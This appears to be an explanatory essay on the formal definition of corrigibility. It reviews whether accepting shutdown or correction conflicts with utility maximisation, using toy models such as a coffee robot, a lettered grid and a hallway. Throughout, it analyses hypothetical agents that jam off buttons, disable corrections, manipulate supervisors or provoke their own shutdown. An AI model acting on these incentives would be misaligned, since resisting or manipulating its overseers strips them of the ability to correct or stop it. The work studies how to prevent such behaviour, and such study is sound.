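# Can corrigibility be defined precisely, and does it conflict with rational agency?

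## What is being tested, and what would count as a test?

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, without manipulating them. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015). They point out that a system that picks its actions to score well on some goal will usually score better if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so it has a reason to resist being switched off or given a different one. This holds even if the system knows that its programmers meant to give it another goal. Since programmers will rarely specify a complicated goal correctly at the first attempt, they would like a system that doesn't resist when they try to correct it.

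Soares and colleagues describe such a system by four criteria, which they offer as a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

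A machine that stops when somebody presses its button might still leave behind helper programs that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues also want a system that never has an incentive to resist, rather than one that has the incentive and must be restrained. They remark that if a toaster design is going to burn the bread, nobody fixes it by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

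### The claim on trial

Yudkowsky doubts that corrigibility is compatible with competent pursuit of goals. He wrote in 2022, "Corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", where consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by their expected results. A year earlier he had argued more precisely that it is very hard to get coherent planning from an agent that is willing to let somebody shut it off, without also giving the agent an incentive to manipulate that person into shutting it off. The agent can fail by resisting shutdown or by seeking it, and Yudkowsky argues that fixing the first failure tends to cause the second.

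He presented corrigibility as something people were not on course to achieve in time, and said explicitly that he was not claiming it was impossible in principle. Max Harms, who writes as Raelifin, reads the claim the same way. He says minds with anti-natural goals can exist, but training one is hard because the pressures that select for intelligence also select for ways of thinking that undermine the goal. That is a claim about how training tends to go, so no theorem about utility functions can directly prove or refute it.

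*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints MIRI's online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to look for theorems. If there were a natural shape for an AI that lets people fix its mistakes, one might hope to find a simple mathematical description of it in toy models. MIRI ran workshops to look for one, with strong mathematicians present, and nobody came up with a really good idea. The supplement adds that real-world complications don't make the problem any easier.

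The first half of this argument seems right, but the second half seems hasty. A toy model leaves out difficulties, but it also leaves out options. For example, its agent may be able to care only about a handful of end states, and the impossibility may come from that restriction. The supplement also acknowledges that the search was small compared with the effort physicists have spent on string theory. Failed toy models are evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, but the strength of that evidence depends on which options each model allowed.

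### A robot, an office and a button

Most of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and the probabilities of reaching each next state after a given action. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. An optimal policy is one that gets the highest expected utility, and there may be more than one.

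Suppose a robot fetches coffee in an office where a supervisor has an off button. The robot makes one choice and then ends in one of three states: Coffee (delivered), Off, or Broken. It can Work, leaving the button alone. The supervisor then presses the button half the time, and otherwise the coffee arrives. The robot can also Jam the button, which succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise breaks the robot. Or it can Provoke, behaving so alarmingly that the supervisor is certain to press the button. Coffee is worth 1, Broken is worth 0, and Off is worth some number *x* that the designer chooses.

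| Action | What it leads to | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Coffee with probability ½, Off with probability ½ | ½ + ½*x* |
| Jam | Coffee with probability *q*, Broken otherwise | *q* |
| Provoke | Off for certain | *x* |

Suppose jamming works nine times in ten, so *q* = 0.9. If the designer gives Off no value (*x* = 0), Work is worth 0.5 and Jam is worth 0.9, so the robot's optimal policy is to jam the button, even if it has no dislike of its supervisor. If the designer overcorrects and sets *x* = 1.2, Provoke is worth 1.2 and Work is worth 1.1, so the optimal policy is to frighten people. Any *x* above 0.8 and below 1 is safe, because Work then beats both alternatives.

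So in this office, setting *x* to 0.9 solves the problem. Whether that counts against Yudkowsky depends on what the test was supposed to be.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem adds

Each row of the table describes a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Choosing a policy means choosing a lottery. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences between lotteries amount to maximising expected utility if they meet four conditions.

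- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if M is at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent ranks higher.

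The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Someone who ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, yet strictly prefers A to C, will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little cash for A. They end up with A again and less cash. Completeness has weaker support. Many philosophers think that rationality constrains the comparisons a person makes but does not require them to compare every pair of options.

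According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function on outcomes represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Such preferences are called VNM-coherent. The encyclopedia uses three holidays to show where the utilities come from. A traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the preferences determine all the other utilities.

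The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves less than people often think. It places no limit on what an outcome can be. "The coffee arrived" is an outcome, and so is "the coffee arrived after the robot jammed the button", and a robot that ranks the second below an honest shutdown can satisfy every axiom. Any proof that corrigibility conflicts with coherence therefore needs a further premise about which features of the world the agent's utility may depend on. The theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but not that the machine contains one. It also gives no reason to expect that a capable agent's preferences will satisfy the axioms, and whether they will is disputed. Soares and colleagues settle this last question by definition, stating in a footnote that by "rational agents" they mean von Neumann-Morgenstern agents.

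### Four things a test has to fix

Start with the definition of corrigibility itself. It can concern what an agent does, what it has an incentive to do, or what it intends, and the literature contains all of these. The original four criteria lean on intention, because the agent must not "attempt" to manipulate. When Soares and colleagues turn to mathematics they switch to incentives, and lay down five desiderata for a utility function:

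1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must give no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It must give no incentive to cause the press.
4. It must favour building subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the ordinary utility function its programmers first wrote for it.

MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal, likewise applies the word to agents with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead define their version by the agent's behaviour and its consequences, because one can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that it maximises utility. Nayebi (2026) keeps the five desiderata and restates them as a definition of corrigibility, but changes the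 first from a description of the agent's utility function to a description of the agent, which "willingly shuts down".

If the office button is on a shelf the robot can't reach, a robot with *x* = 0 behaves impeccably, although it would jam the button if it could. It passes a test of behaviour but fails a test of incentives, at least if the incentive test covers what the robot would do with more options. Intent is different from both behaviour and incentives. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures the programmers and so makes them less likely to press the button. The agent has manipulated nobody, but a definition that counts every influence on the button as manipulation would wrongly classify it as manipulative.

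A test must also say which utility functions it allows. The coffee robot's utility depends only on the final state. If it also depended on the action, with 10 subtracted for Jam and for Provoke, Work would be the best choice for every *q* and for any *x* between 0 and 1. This shows little about corrigibility in general, because the designer has listed the bad actions in advance. Soares and colleagues object to such penalties because an agent that has a reason to mislead its programmers, and is penalized for "deception", has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that fall outside the definition. Still, the example shows that the choice of allowed functions matters. The wider the class, the easier it is to find a corrigible utility function and the more an impossibility proof would mean. Alex Turner's incoherence result, for instance, is about agents whose utility depends on the final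 state.

Whether a robot counts as corrigible also depends on the class of environments considered. The setting *x* = 0.9 was safe when jamming worked nine times in ten. If jamming works 96 times in 100, Work is worth 0.95 and Jam 0.96, so the same robot with the same utility function tries to jam the button. A proof of corrigibility for one small environment may therefore be little evidence of corrigibility in others, which are the ones that matter for a system meant to cope with situations its makers did not foresee.

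This leads to the order of the quantifiers, which is easy to miss and does a lot of the work. Consider all the offices in which jamming is less than perfectly reliable, so that *q* can be any probability below 1. Two statements sound alike:

- For every office, there is a value of *x* that makes Work the only optimal choice.
- There is a value of *x* that makes Work the only optimal choice in every office.

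The first statement is true. Work beats Jam when *x* is greater than 2*q* − 1 and beats Provoke when *x* is less than 1, and some *x* always meets both conditions. The second is false. For any *x* below 1, some office has a *q* greater than (1 + *x*)/2, and Jam wins there. If *x* is 1 or more, Provoke does at least as well as Work in every office. Somebody who knows the office can tune the robot to it, but no single setting works for a manufacturer that ships the same robot to every office. The second statement is closer to what people hope for from corrigibility, but it is also harder to satisfy, so a theorem that disproves it doesn't disprove the first. A designer might also let the value of shutdown vary with the odds, and several of the later proposals try to do that.

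The word "only" matters when choices tie. At *x* = 1 exactly, Work and Provoke are both worth 1, and Jam is worth less. Work is then an optimal choice in every one of these offices, though not the only one, so the robot passes a test that merely requires some optimal policy to behave well. The tie is easily broken. If the robot drops one cup in five when it works, and a dropped cup is worth 0, Work falls to 0.9 while Provoke stays at 1.

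### Agents that pass without being any use

Some agents pass a badly designed test for reasons that have nothing to do with corrigibility. If an agent assigns the same utility to Coffee, Off and Broken, all its actions in the office are equally good. Work is then optimal whatever the dynamics, under one fixed utility function that depends only on final states, so the agent satisfies both the strict order of quantifiers and the restriction to the narrow class of utilities. It is also VNM-coherent, since indifference between all lotteries violates none of the axioms. But jamming the button and provoking the supervisor are optimal too, and the agent has no reason to prefer fetching coffee to any other action. A test would exclude this agent if it required *every* optimal policy to accept correction, or if it required the agent to prefer some outcomes to others.

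An agent that always shuts itself down is harder to exclude, because its behaviour is safe in the narrow sense that it never disobeys a shutdown command and has no need to deceive anyone about one. It satisfies Carey and Everitt's behavioural definition, provided that shutting down does no harm. The definition requires obedience, and this agent is off whenever a person asks it to be. The definition also requires that the person ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, which holds automatically because continuing and stopping have the same result for this agent. This outcome fits Carey and Everitt's aim, since an agent that is harmlessly off does not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline, which is what they set out to guarantee.

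It would not answer Yudkowsky, whose claim concerns agents that plan competently towards a goal. The desiderata of Soares and colleagues are better suited to that question. An agent that presses its own shutdown button violates the third desideratum. One that stops working when nobody has pressed the button violates the fifth, which requires it to maximise its ordinary utility function until then.

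## Can one fixed utility function over outcomes make an agent accept every correction?

The coffee robot's supervisor could intervene only by switching the robot off. People will also want to redirect AI systems, often towards something they hadn't thought of when they built them. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, studied this kind of correction in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021). He had found no formal analysis of Yudkowsky's claim, so he wrote one. He counts an agent as corrigible if it lets people change its policy and has no incentive to manipulate them.

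### Three letters and two colours

An agent moves among three locations, A, B and C, for ten time steps. It starts at B and receives a reward only for its final state, so the reward serves as its utility. Its actions are left, right, do nothing, and disable. At the first step, people try to correct it.

- If the agent chooses disable, the correction fails. The agent enters states that TurnTrout draws in red, where it can move freely among A, B and C until time runs out.
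- If it chooses anything else, people replace its policy with one of their own. It enters blue states, where its choices no longer matter. If the new policy leads to A, the agent ends at A.

The agent knows all this when it plans. It treats the correction as a fact about its environment, which avoids the hard question of how an agent should reason about changes to its own mind.

When people correct towards A, four endings are possible: blue A, red A, red B and red C. An agent is *weakly corrigible* to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies does not begin with disable. It is *strictly corrigible* if none of them begins with disable. Accepting the correction earns the reward of blue A, and disabling earns the highest reward among the red letters. So weak corrigibility means blue A is worth at least as much as every red letter, and strict corrigibility means it is worth more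 than every red letter.

Suppose blue A is worth 5, and red A, B and C are worth 0, 7 and 2. The agent disables the correction and stays at B. If blue A were worth 8, the agent would be strictly corrigible, even though it would still choose red B over red A.

This definition captures tolerance of correction but leaves out honesty, repairing safety measures and building obedient subagents. TurnTrout considers manipulation only later, when changing the dynamics.

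### How many reward functions accept the correction?

TurnTrout first estimates how common corrigible reward functions are, using a method from his work on power-seeking. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) shuffle a reward function by assigning the same list of rewards to different states. The set of all shuffled versions is the function's orbit. They proved that in many environments, at least half of the functions in every orbit favour keeping options open. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so most shuffled versions favour avoiding it.

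*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man as a small example. Suppose a game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of these assignments, and survival is the better choice in the other four.

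The ratio doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If death is the single best ending, swapping its utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best. Different swaps never produce the same arrangement, because we can tell from the result which ending now has the highest utility, and swapping that utility back with death's recovers the original. So for every arrangement that favours death, there are two distinct ones that favour survival.

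The same argument works with the coloured letters. If blue A is the single best ending, its reward can be swapped with that of any of the three red endings, so at most 1/4 of the shuffles make accepting the correction strictly optimal. Rewards of 9, 6, 3 and 0 can be arranged in 24 ways, and blue A gets the 9 in six of them. With *n* letters there are *n* red endings and one blue one, so the bound is 1/(*n* + 1), or one shuffle in 1,001 for a thousand letters. Turner had already worked out the general rule, which he calls a scaling law, in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*.

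If the reward function doesn't depend on colour, blue A and red A count as the same ending. That leaves three endings, so TurnTrout's bound becomes 1/3, or 1/*n* in general.

Ties complicate these figures. This table gives the share of shuffles that accept the correction to A when the reward function can see colour:

| Rewards on the four endings | Strictly corrigible | Weakly corrigible |
|---|---|---|
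| 9, 6, 3, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 9, 9, 3, 0 | none | 1/2 |
| 9, 9, 9, 0 | none | 3/4 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | none | all |

If *k* endings share the top reward, the weak share is *k*/(*n* + 1). So the bound of 1/(*n* + 1) holds for strict corrigibility under every reward function, but fails for weak corrigibility when endings tie for the top reward.

The colour-blind figures need more revision. TurnTrout gives 1/*n* as the bound on weak corrigibility, but this holds only if a single letter has the top reward. With rewards of 9, 9 and 0 the share is 2/3, and a constant reward is weakly corrigible to everything. The bound of 1/3 on strict corrigibility is true but very loose, because the real figure is zero. Whenever A is the best letter, an agent can disable the correction, walk to A and earn as much as it would by accepting the correction. TurnTrout notes that corrigibility is only weak in this case.

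Rewards drawn at random from a continuous range almost never tie, but a designer can create a tie deliberately.

### What the counts leave out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every shuffle equal weight, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them, so what would maximise most shuffles is weak evidence of what that agent will do. To turn the 1/4 into a forecast, someone would have to show that training is about as likely to produce one shuffle as another.

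Thorstad also shows how easily the counts change. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most shuffles favour entering Dreamland.

The count in TurnTrout's environment also depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Suppose a corrected agent always ends at A, but may choose which of nine chairs to sit in. Now there are nine blue endings and three red ones, and if the twelve rewards differ, accepting the correction is strictly optimal in three quarters of the shuffles. Adding chairs surely doesn't make the agent safer. A sensible agent would value the nine chairs about equally, and if so, shuffling their rewards independently is a poor model of its values. The same problem undermines the original 1/4, which relies on treating red A, red B and red C as separate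 outcomes. The count does show that strict acceptance needs a particular arrangement of rewards, but not how likely a trained system is to have one.

TurnTrout thinks a different assumption matters most, namely that people choose the same correction whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that they would choose A by default, but the agent can talk them into B or C. The agent can then reach all six coloured endings. If the six rewards differ, the highest falls on blue A in 1/6 of the shuffles, and the agent accepts the correction without manipulating anyone. It falls on blue B or blue C in another 1/3, and the agent accepts the correction after persuading people to choose that letter. In the remaining half it falls on a red letter, and the agent disables the correction. So influence over the correction makes the agent less likely to resist it, but gives the agent a reason to manipulate people.

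### Why no colour-blind reward works

So far people have corrected the agent towards A. But if they had known at the outset that A was right, they could have built an agent that goes to A. They want one reward function that makes the agent accept a correction to whichever of A, B or C they later choose.

Suppose the reward function doesn't depend on colour, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the rewards of the three letters. Accepting a correction to A earns *a*. Disabling the correction earns the largest of *a*, *b* and *c*, because the agent can then go to any letter. Strict corrigibility requires *a* to be greater than that maximum, which is impossible because the maximum is at least *a*, so an agent with this reward function can't be strictly corrigible to even one correction.

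Weak corrigibility to A requires *a* to be at least as large as *b* and *c*. Likewise, weak corrigibility to B requires *b* to be at least as large as *a* and *c*, and weak corrigibility to C requires *c* to be at least as large as *a* and *b*. All three conditions hold only if *a* = *b* = *c*. The agent is then as indifferent as the coffee robot that valued Coffee, Off and Broken equally.

An agent can be weakly corrigible to some corrections without being indifferent among all outcomes. If *a* and *b* are 5 and *c* is 1, it may accept a correction to A or to B. But, as TurnTrout observes, it was already indifferent between A and B. The designers would have to give exactly equal rewards to all the options they might later want, which he calls unnatural.

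### Letting the reward see colour

The contradiction disappears if the reward can depend on whether a letter is blue or red. If the blue letters are worth 11, 12 and 13 and the red letters 1, 2 and 3, every blue ending is worth more than every red one, so the agent is strictly corrigible to all three corrections. It is also VNM-coherent, and it isn't indifferent between outcomes. So far, accepting correction doesn't conflict with maximising a utility function.

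The conflict appears when the dynamics change. If people no longer intend to correct the agent but it can manipulate them into doing so, the agent manipulates them, because an ending with correction is worth at least 11 and an ending without correction is worth at most 3.

According to TurnTrout, a reward function ranks the endings in the same order whatever the dynamics are. If a corrected ending is worth the same as its uncorrected counterpart, the agent can't strictly prefer correction. If every corrected ending is worth more, the agent will try to get itself corrected.

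A commenter under TurnTrout's post objected that the example leaves the agent no acceptable option. With only two colours, an agent that has disabled nothing and has not been corrected still counts as red. The commenter proposed a third class, black, for such agents. A low reward on red then deters disabling, and the designer can set the value of black separately.

Suppose an agent works in an office. On Monday its supervisor plans to correct it, and the agent can accept the correction (blue), disable the correction (red) or talk the supervisor out of it (black). On Tuesday the supervisor plans no correction, and the agent can carry on with its work (black), provoke a correction (blue) or disable the correction mechanism (red).

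| Blue, black, red | Best action on Monday | Best action on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Provoke a correction |
| 1, 2, 0 | Talk the supervisor out of it | Carry on |
| 1, 1, 0 | Accept or talk the supervisor out of it | Carry on or provoke a correction |

The red states no longer cause a problem, since the agent never disables anything. But guaranteeing good behaviour on Monday requires blue to be worth more than black, and guaranteeing it on Tuesday requires the reverse. The agent can behave well on both days only if blue and black are worth the same, as in the last row, and then it can also manipulate on both days.

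The argument assumes only that an agent can't strictly prefer blue to black and also strictly prefer black to blue. It doesn't use the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem's continuity or independence axioms, so the term "VNM-incoherent" makes the requirement sound more technical than it is.

### The tie is better than it looks, but fragile

Suppose we bring the letters back, with black A, B and C worth 1, 2 and 5, every blue letter worth 5, and every red letter worth 0. If nobody interferes, the agent goes to C, the letter it prefers. If people correct it towards any letter, it loses nothing by accepting, and it strictly prefers not to disable the correction. So with a third colour, an agent can be weakly corrigible to every correction and still do useful work, which the two-colour proof seemed to rule out.

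This works only because 5 is exactly what the agent can get when people leave it alone. Suppose the floor is slippery, and an agent heading for C arrives nine times in ten and otherwise ends at B. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, while provoking a correction is worth 5, so the agent provokes one. If instead a door opens to a fourth location worth 6 in black, the agent talks its supervisor out of correcting it.

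A designer who knew about the floor could lower the blue rewards to 4.7, but no single number works for every floor. The commenter proposed a compensating reward that depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose from the correction. TurnTrout replied that manipulation would still be weakly optimal.

Another option is to drop the requirement that an agent avoid causing shutdown requests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) does this on the grounds that encouraging shutdown need not be undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. The paper deals with shutdown, not redirection. If the same relaxation applied to correction, the agent in the table's first row would pass, because it never prevents a correction. But it provokes one every Tuesday, even when nothing is wrong. A fixed preference for blue over black doesn't distinguish an agent that confesses to a dangerous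 plan from one that pesters people for corrections.

### The hallway argument

The comments on TurnTrout's post contain a shorter argument for the same conclusion. An agent walks along a hallway that has a switch with two positions, L and R. People want the agent to head for the left end when the switch is at L and the right end when it is at R. They set the switch to R, and the agent walks right. They flip it to L, and the agent turns round. When they flip it back to R, the agent turns again and passes a spot it has already passed.

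Suppose the agent's utility depends only on its position, and it always moves towards higher utility. No such utility function can make it walk from square 5 to square 6 and later walk back, because square 6 would need to have both higher and lower utility than square 5.

The agent in this argument is supposed to foresee every flip of the switch, so new information can't explain why it turned round. The argument's conclusion is that an agent can't accept repeated corrections while maximising one utility function over world states, though it might still rewrite its utility function after each correction.

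However, this argument has a gap when the agent plans ahead. If only its final position counts, any route that ends in the right place is optimal, so walking back and forth doesn't rule out a utility function over position alone. Comparing two hallways closes the gap. If the switch stays at R in one and at L in the other, the right end must be better in the first and the left end in the second. Position alone can't rank the ends both ways, just as rewards that ignore colour couldn't rank A, B and C above one another.

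The argument fails if the state includes the switch, because a single fixed utility function can then produce exactly the behaviour that people wanted. Suppose the squares are numbered from 0 on the left to 10 on the right. The utility is the number of the agent's square when the switch is at R, and 10 minus that number when it is at L. An agent on square 6 with the switch at R has utility 6. Somebody flips the switch, and the utility drops to 4. The agent walks to square 5 and gets 5. Somebody flips the switch back, which leaves the utility at 5, and the agent walks right again. Each of the agent's own steps increases its utility, and the only drop comes when somebody flips the switch.

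But the agent now has an incentive to control the switch. If it is on square 3 with five steps left and the switch is at R, it can do no better than reach square 8, for a utility of 8. If it uses one step to flip the switch to L, it can reach square 0 in three more and get 10. An agent that can reach the switch, or influence the person who controls it, will therefore flip it or get that person to flip it. With plenty of time left, the agent can get 10 at either end and has no incentive to interfere, but this is another exact tie, and a deadline is enough to break it.

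### What Turner proved, and for which environments

The argument establishes three things, each under its own conditions:

1. Suppose an agent can avoid a correction and still reach the ending to which the correction would have led. Then no utility function that treats these two versions of the ending alike makes the agent strictly corrigible to that correction.
2. Suppose people may correct towards any letter, and an agent that avoids correction can reach every letter. Then a colour-blind utility function makes the agent weakly corrigible to all the corrections only if it is constant across the letters.
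3. Suppose the same corrected and uncorrected endings occur in two environments. In one, people plan a correction and the agent can avert it; in the other, they plan none and the agent can cause it. If each choice leads to its ending for certain, no fixed utility function over these endings makes good behaviour the only optimal choice in both environments.

TurnTrout claimed less than this. When a commenter suggested a bolder title, saying that corrigibility is never VNM-coherent in Markov decision processes, he replied that he had shown it only for this environment and that a more general theorem might exist. The proofs carry over to larger environments that meet the conditions above, because they use so little of the original layout, but not to environments where resisting correction is risky. For example, the coffee robot with *x* = 0.9 strictly preferred to leave its button alone, since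 jamming failed one time in ten.

TurnTrout also left open what would happen if the agent collected reward at every step. If the reward is colour-blind and all steps count equally, part of the result no longer holds. In the original diagram, an agent that disables correction lands on red B, while an agent that accepts correction and moves left lands on blue A at once. An agent that likes A best reaches it a step sooner by accepting a correction to A, so it is strictly corrigible to that correction.

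As before, the agent can't accept all three corrections unless its reward is the same for every letter. If some letter is worth more than B, accepting a correction to B gives the agent at most one step at the better letter, while disabling the correction takes one step at B and leaves all the rest for the better letter. If B is at least as good as the others but some letter is worse, the agent will disable a correction to that letter and stay at B.

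An impossibility result by Nayebi covers a wider class of environments, including ones that the agent only partly observes. It states that no agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata across the class. Every environment in the class has catastrophic states with positive reward, a shutdown action that makes all later rewards 0, and a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary one. The result depends heavily on these premises. TurnTrout lets the designer choose the value of every ending and still finds a conflict, whereas Nayebi fixes the value of shutdown at 0 and makes tampering highly rewarding. Nayebi's result is therefore weaker evidence than TurnTrout's that coherence itself is the obstacle.

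The most important restriction in TurnTrout's case is on what utility may depend on. Another commenter accordingly restated the result as the claim that a utility function that evaluates only the final state is not always enough to make a maximising agent corrigible. TurnTrout later judged the post correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment.

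## Does the conflict remain when utility can depend on actions and histories?

The commenter who restated TurnTrout's result as a limit on final-state utility had worked on designs for corrigible agents since 2019. This commenter sees corrigibility as a preference about how an agent reaches its final state, so a function of the final state alone was unlikely to express it. The proof should fail once utility can depend on the whole path to that state.

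This is largely right, but the class of utility functions that most easily escapes the proof can also justify any behaviour, so escaping the proof shows less than one might hope.

### Adding actions

The incoherence remains when utility depends on the final state and the last action, as TurnTrout thought it would. In his environment, the agent disables the correction at the first of ten steps, while the reward depends only on the tenth. By then, an agent that disabled the correction can stand on the same letter and make the same move as one that accepted it. With three possible last moves (left, right, do nothing), there are nine endings instead of three. If the reward ignores colour, the agent is weakly corrigible to every correction only if all nine endings give the same reward. The coffee robot was a special case because it made only one choice, so its last action was also the one that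 jammed the button.

If utility adds up rewards along the path and can penalize actions, an agent can be strictly corrigible to all three corrections even when A, B and C have different rewards. Suppose each step on a letter earns between 0 and 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total reward can then never exceed 10, however long the agent runs. If the action "disable" carries a penalty of 11, an agent that disables the correction at the first step ends up below zero, while one that accepts ends up at zero or above. Waiting to disable doesn't help, because the penalty and all later rewards shrink at the same rate. The proof relied on an agent that disables the correction and walks to A doing as well as one that accepts. With the penalty, it does worse.

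TurnTrout thought this kind of penalty might help, but called it a "hacky prohibition". The commenter replied that, if anything, the proof had shown that corrigibility may need hacky prohibitions.

### Forbidding "disable"

A utility function over whole histories can state the prohibition directly. TurnTrout passed on this one from an online chat:

*u*(history) = 0 if the agent ever took "disable", and *R*(last state) otherwise,

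where *R* is positive everywhere. Let *R* be 1, 2 and 5 for A, B and C. If people correct the agent towards A, accepting is worth 1 and disabling is worth 0. The agent also has no general reason to get itself corrected, since C is worth 5 whether it goes there freely or under correction.

TurnTrout objected that the function merely picks out the bad action and rules it out, without reasoning about why it is bad, and that manipulation can still be weakly optimal, meaning that it does as well as honest behaviour. The second objection understates the problem, because manipulation can be strictly better. If people intend to correct this agent towards A and it can talk them into choosing C, manipulation is worth 5 and honesty is worth 1.

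A designer could also forbid manipulation. The previous office example produced a contradiction because "not corrected" had to be worth less than "corrected" on Monday and more on Tuesday. Utility over histories removes the contradiction because it can assign different values to different ways of ending up uncorrected. "The supervisor planned a correction and the agent talked her out of it" can be worth 0, while "nobody planned a correction and the agent carried on" is worth 1. However, the designer now has to say which sequences of words count as talking somebody out of something, which is open to Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties for deception.

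### Histories can justify anything

A robot can either halt or work, and its supervisor tells it either to stop or to carry on. There are four possible histories and four policies. Each row below gives a utility function that makes the policy on the left the only optimal one, provided that either instruction might come.

| Policy | Told to stop, halts | Told to stop, works | Told to carry on, halts | Told to carry on, works |
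|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always work | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always halt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises a utility function over histories can display any outward behaviour, a point Steve Byrnes credits to Rohin Shah in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). One can construct such a function for a policy already chosen by assigning 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.

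Over many steps, the recipe assigns a utility of 1 to each step on which the agent does what the policy prescribes. Shutdown causes a small technical problem here, because disobeying can earn a higher total. Suppose a robot is told to shut down at the first of ten steps. If it obeys, the counting stops and it gets a total of 1. If it ignores the instruction, it gets 0 for that step, but if the supervisor then gives up and lets it work, it can follow the policy for the other nine steps and get 9. Assigning no utility after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

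So every policy, corrigible or not, is VNM-coherent over histories. The fact that a corrigible policy is coherent in this sense is therefore not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's claim.

TurnTrout's counting argument also gives a different result when utility depends on histories. His environment has four actions. If all four are available at every step, and histories record them even when they have no effect, a quarter of all possible histories begin with "disable". When utilities without ties are shuffled over these histories, disabling the correction is optimal in exactly 1/4 of the shuffles, compared with 3/4 with the coloured letters. TurnTrout concluded that coherence over histories is no evidence about what an agent will do. Favouring simple utility functions doesn't help much with prediction either, since fairly short programs can make any given sequence of actions optimal.

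As a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out, Soares and colleagues had already defined utility over a first action, an observation and a second action, which is the complete history of their scenario. So they did not get stuck because they considered only final states. They wanted a general method that makes an ordinary utility function corrigible without anyone writing out the right policy in advance, which is harder than finding a single corrigible utility function.

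### Control depends on what would have happened

A researcher who writes as tailcalled thinks histories are both too broad and too narrow a basis for utility. They are too broad because they allow the arbitrary functions in the table. They are too narrow because they record only what happened, while "people can switch the robot off" is a claim about what would happen if somebody tried. If nobody touches the button, an obedient robot and one that would have ignored the button can leave identical histories.

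One could instead reward the robot for halting if the button is pressed and for working if it isn't. But tailcalled objected that this only rewards the press and the halt for occurring together, whereas people wanted the press to cause the halt. Suppose the reward is 1 in either case, but the robot drops one cup in five, so its average reward for working is only 0.8. It then gets more reward by having somebody press the button and halting.

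In *Stop button* (2021), tailcalled proposes scoring a policy in two imagined worlds. In one, a person tries to press the button, whatever the AI has done to influence that person. In the other, nobody tries. The utility is

*U* = *B*ₛ + *V*_f,

where *B*ₛ is 1 if the AI gets shut down in the first world and 0 if it doesn't, and *V*_f is how well the AI achieves its ordinary goal in the second. Applied to the coffee robot, whose attempt to jam the button works with probability *q*, this gives:

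| Action | Shut down if someone tries | Coffee if nobody tries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jam | 0 | *q* | *q* |
| Provoke | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Work is the best choice in every office, however reliable jamming is, which no fixed value for the Off state could achieve. Provoking the supervisor no longer helps the agent, because the calculation already fixes, in both worlds, whether she wants to press the button. Dropped cups don't change the result, since Work is then still worth 1.8.

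tailcalled lists several of the proposal's gaps. The AI has no reason to connect its other projects to the button. If it shuts down when asked but its drones carry on and kill everyone, it still gets full utility. It also has a reason to build elaborate systems for detecting whether anyone wants to press the button, and to keep people alive, perhaps in terrible conditions, so that they can want to press it.

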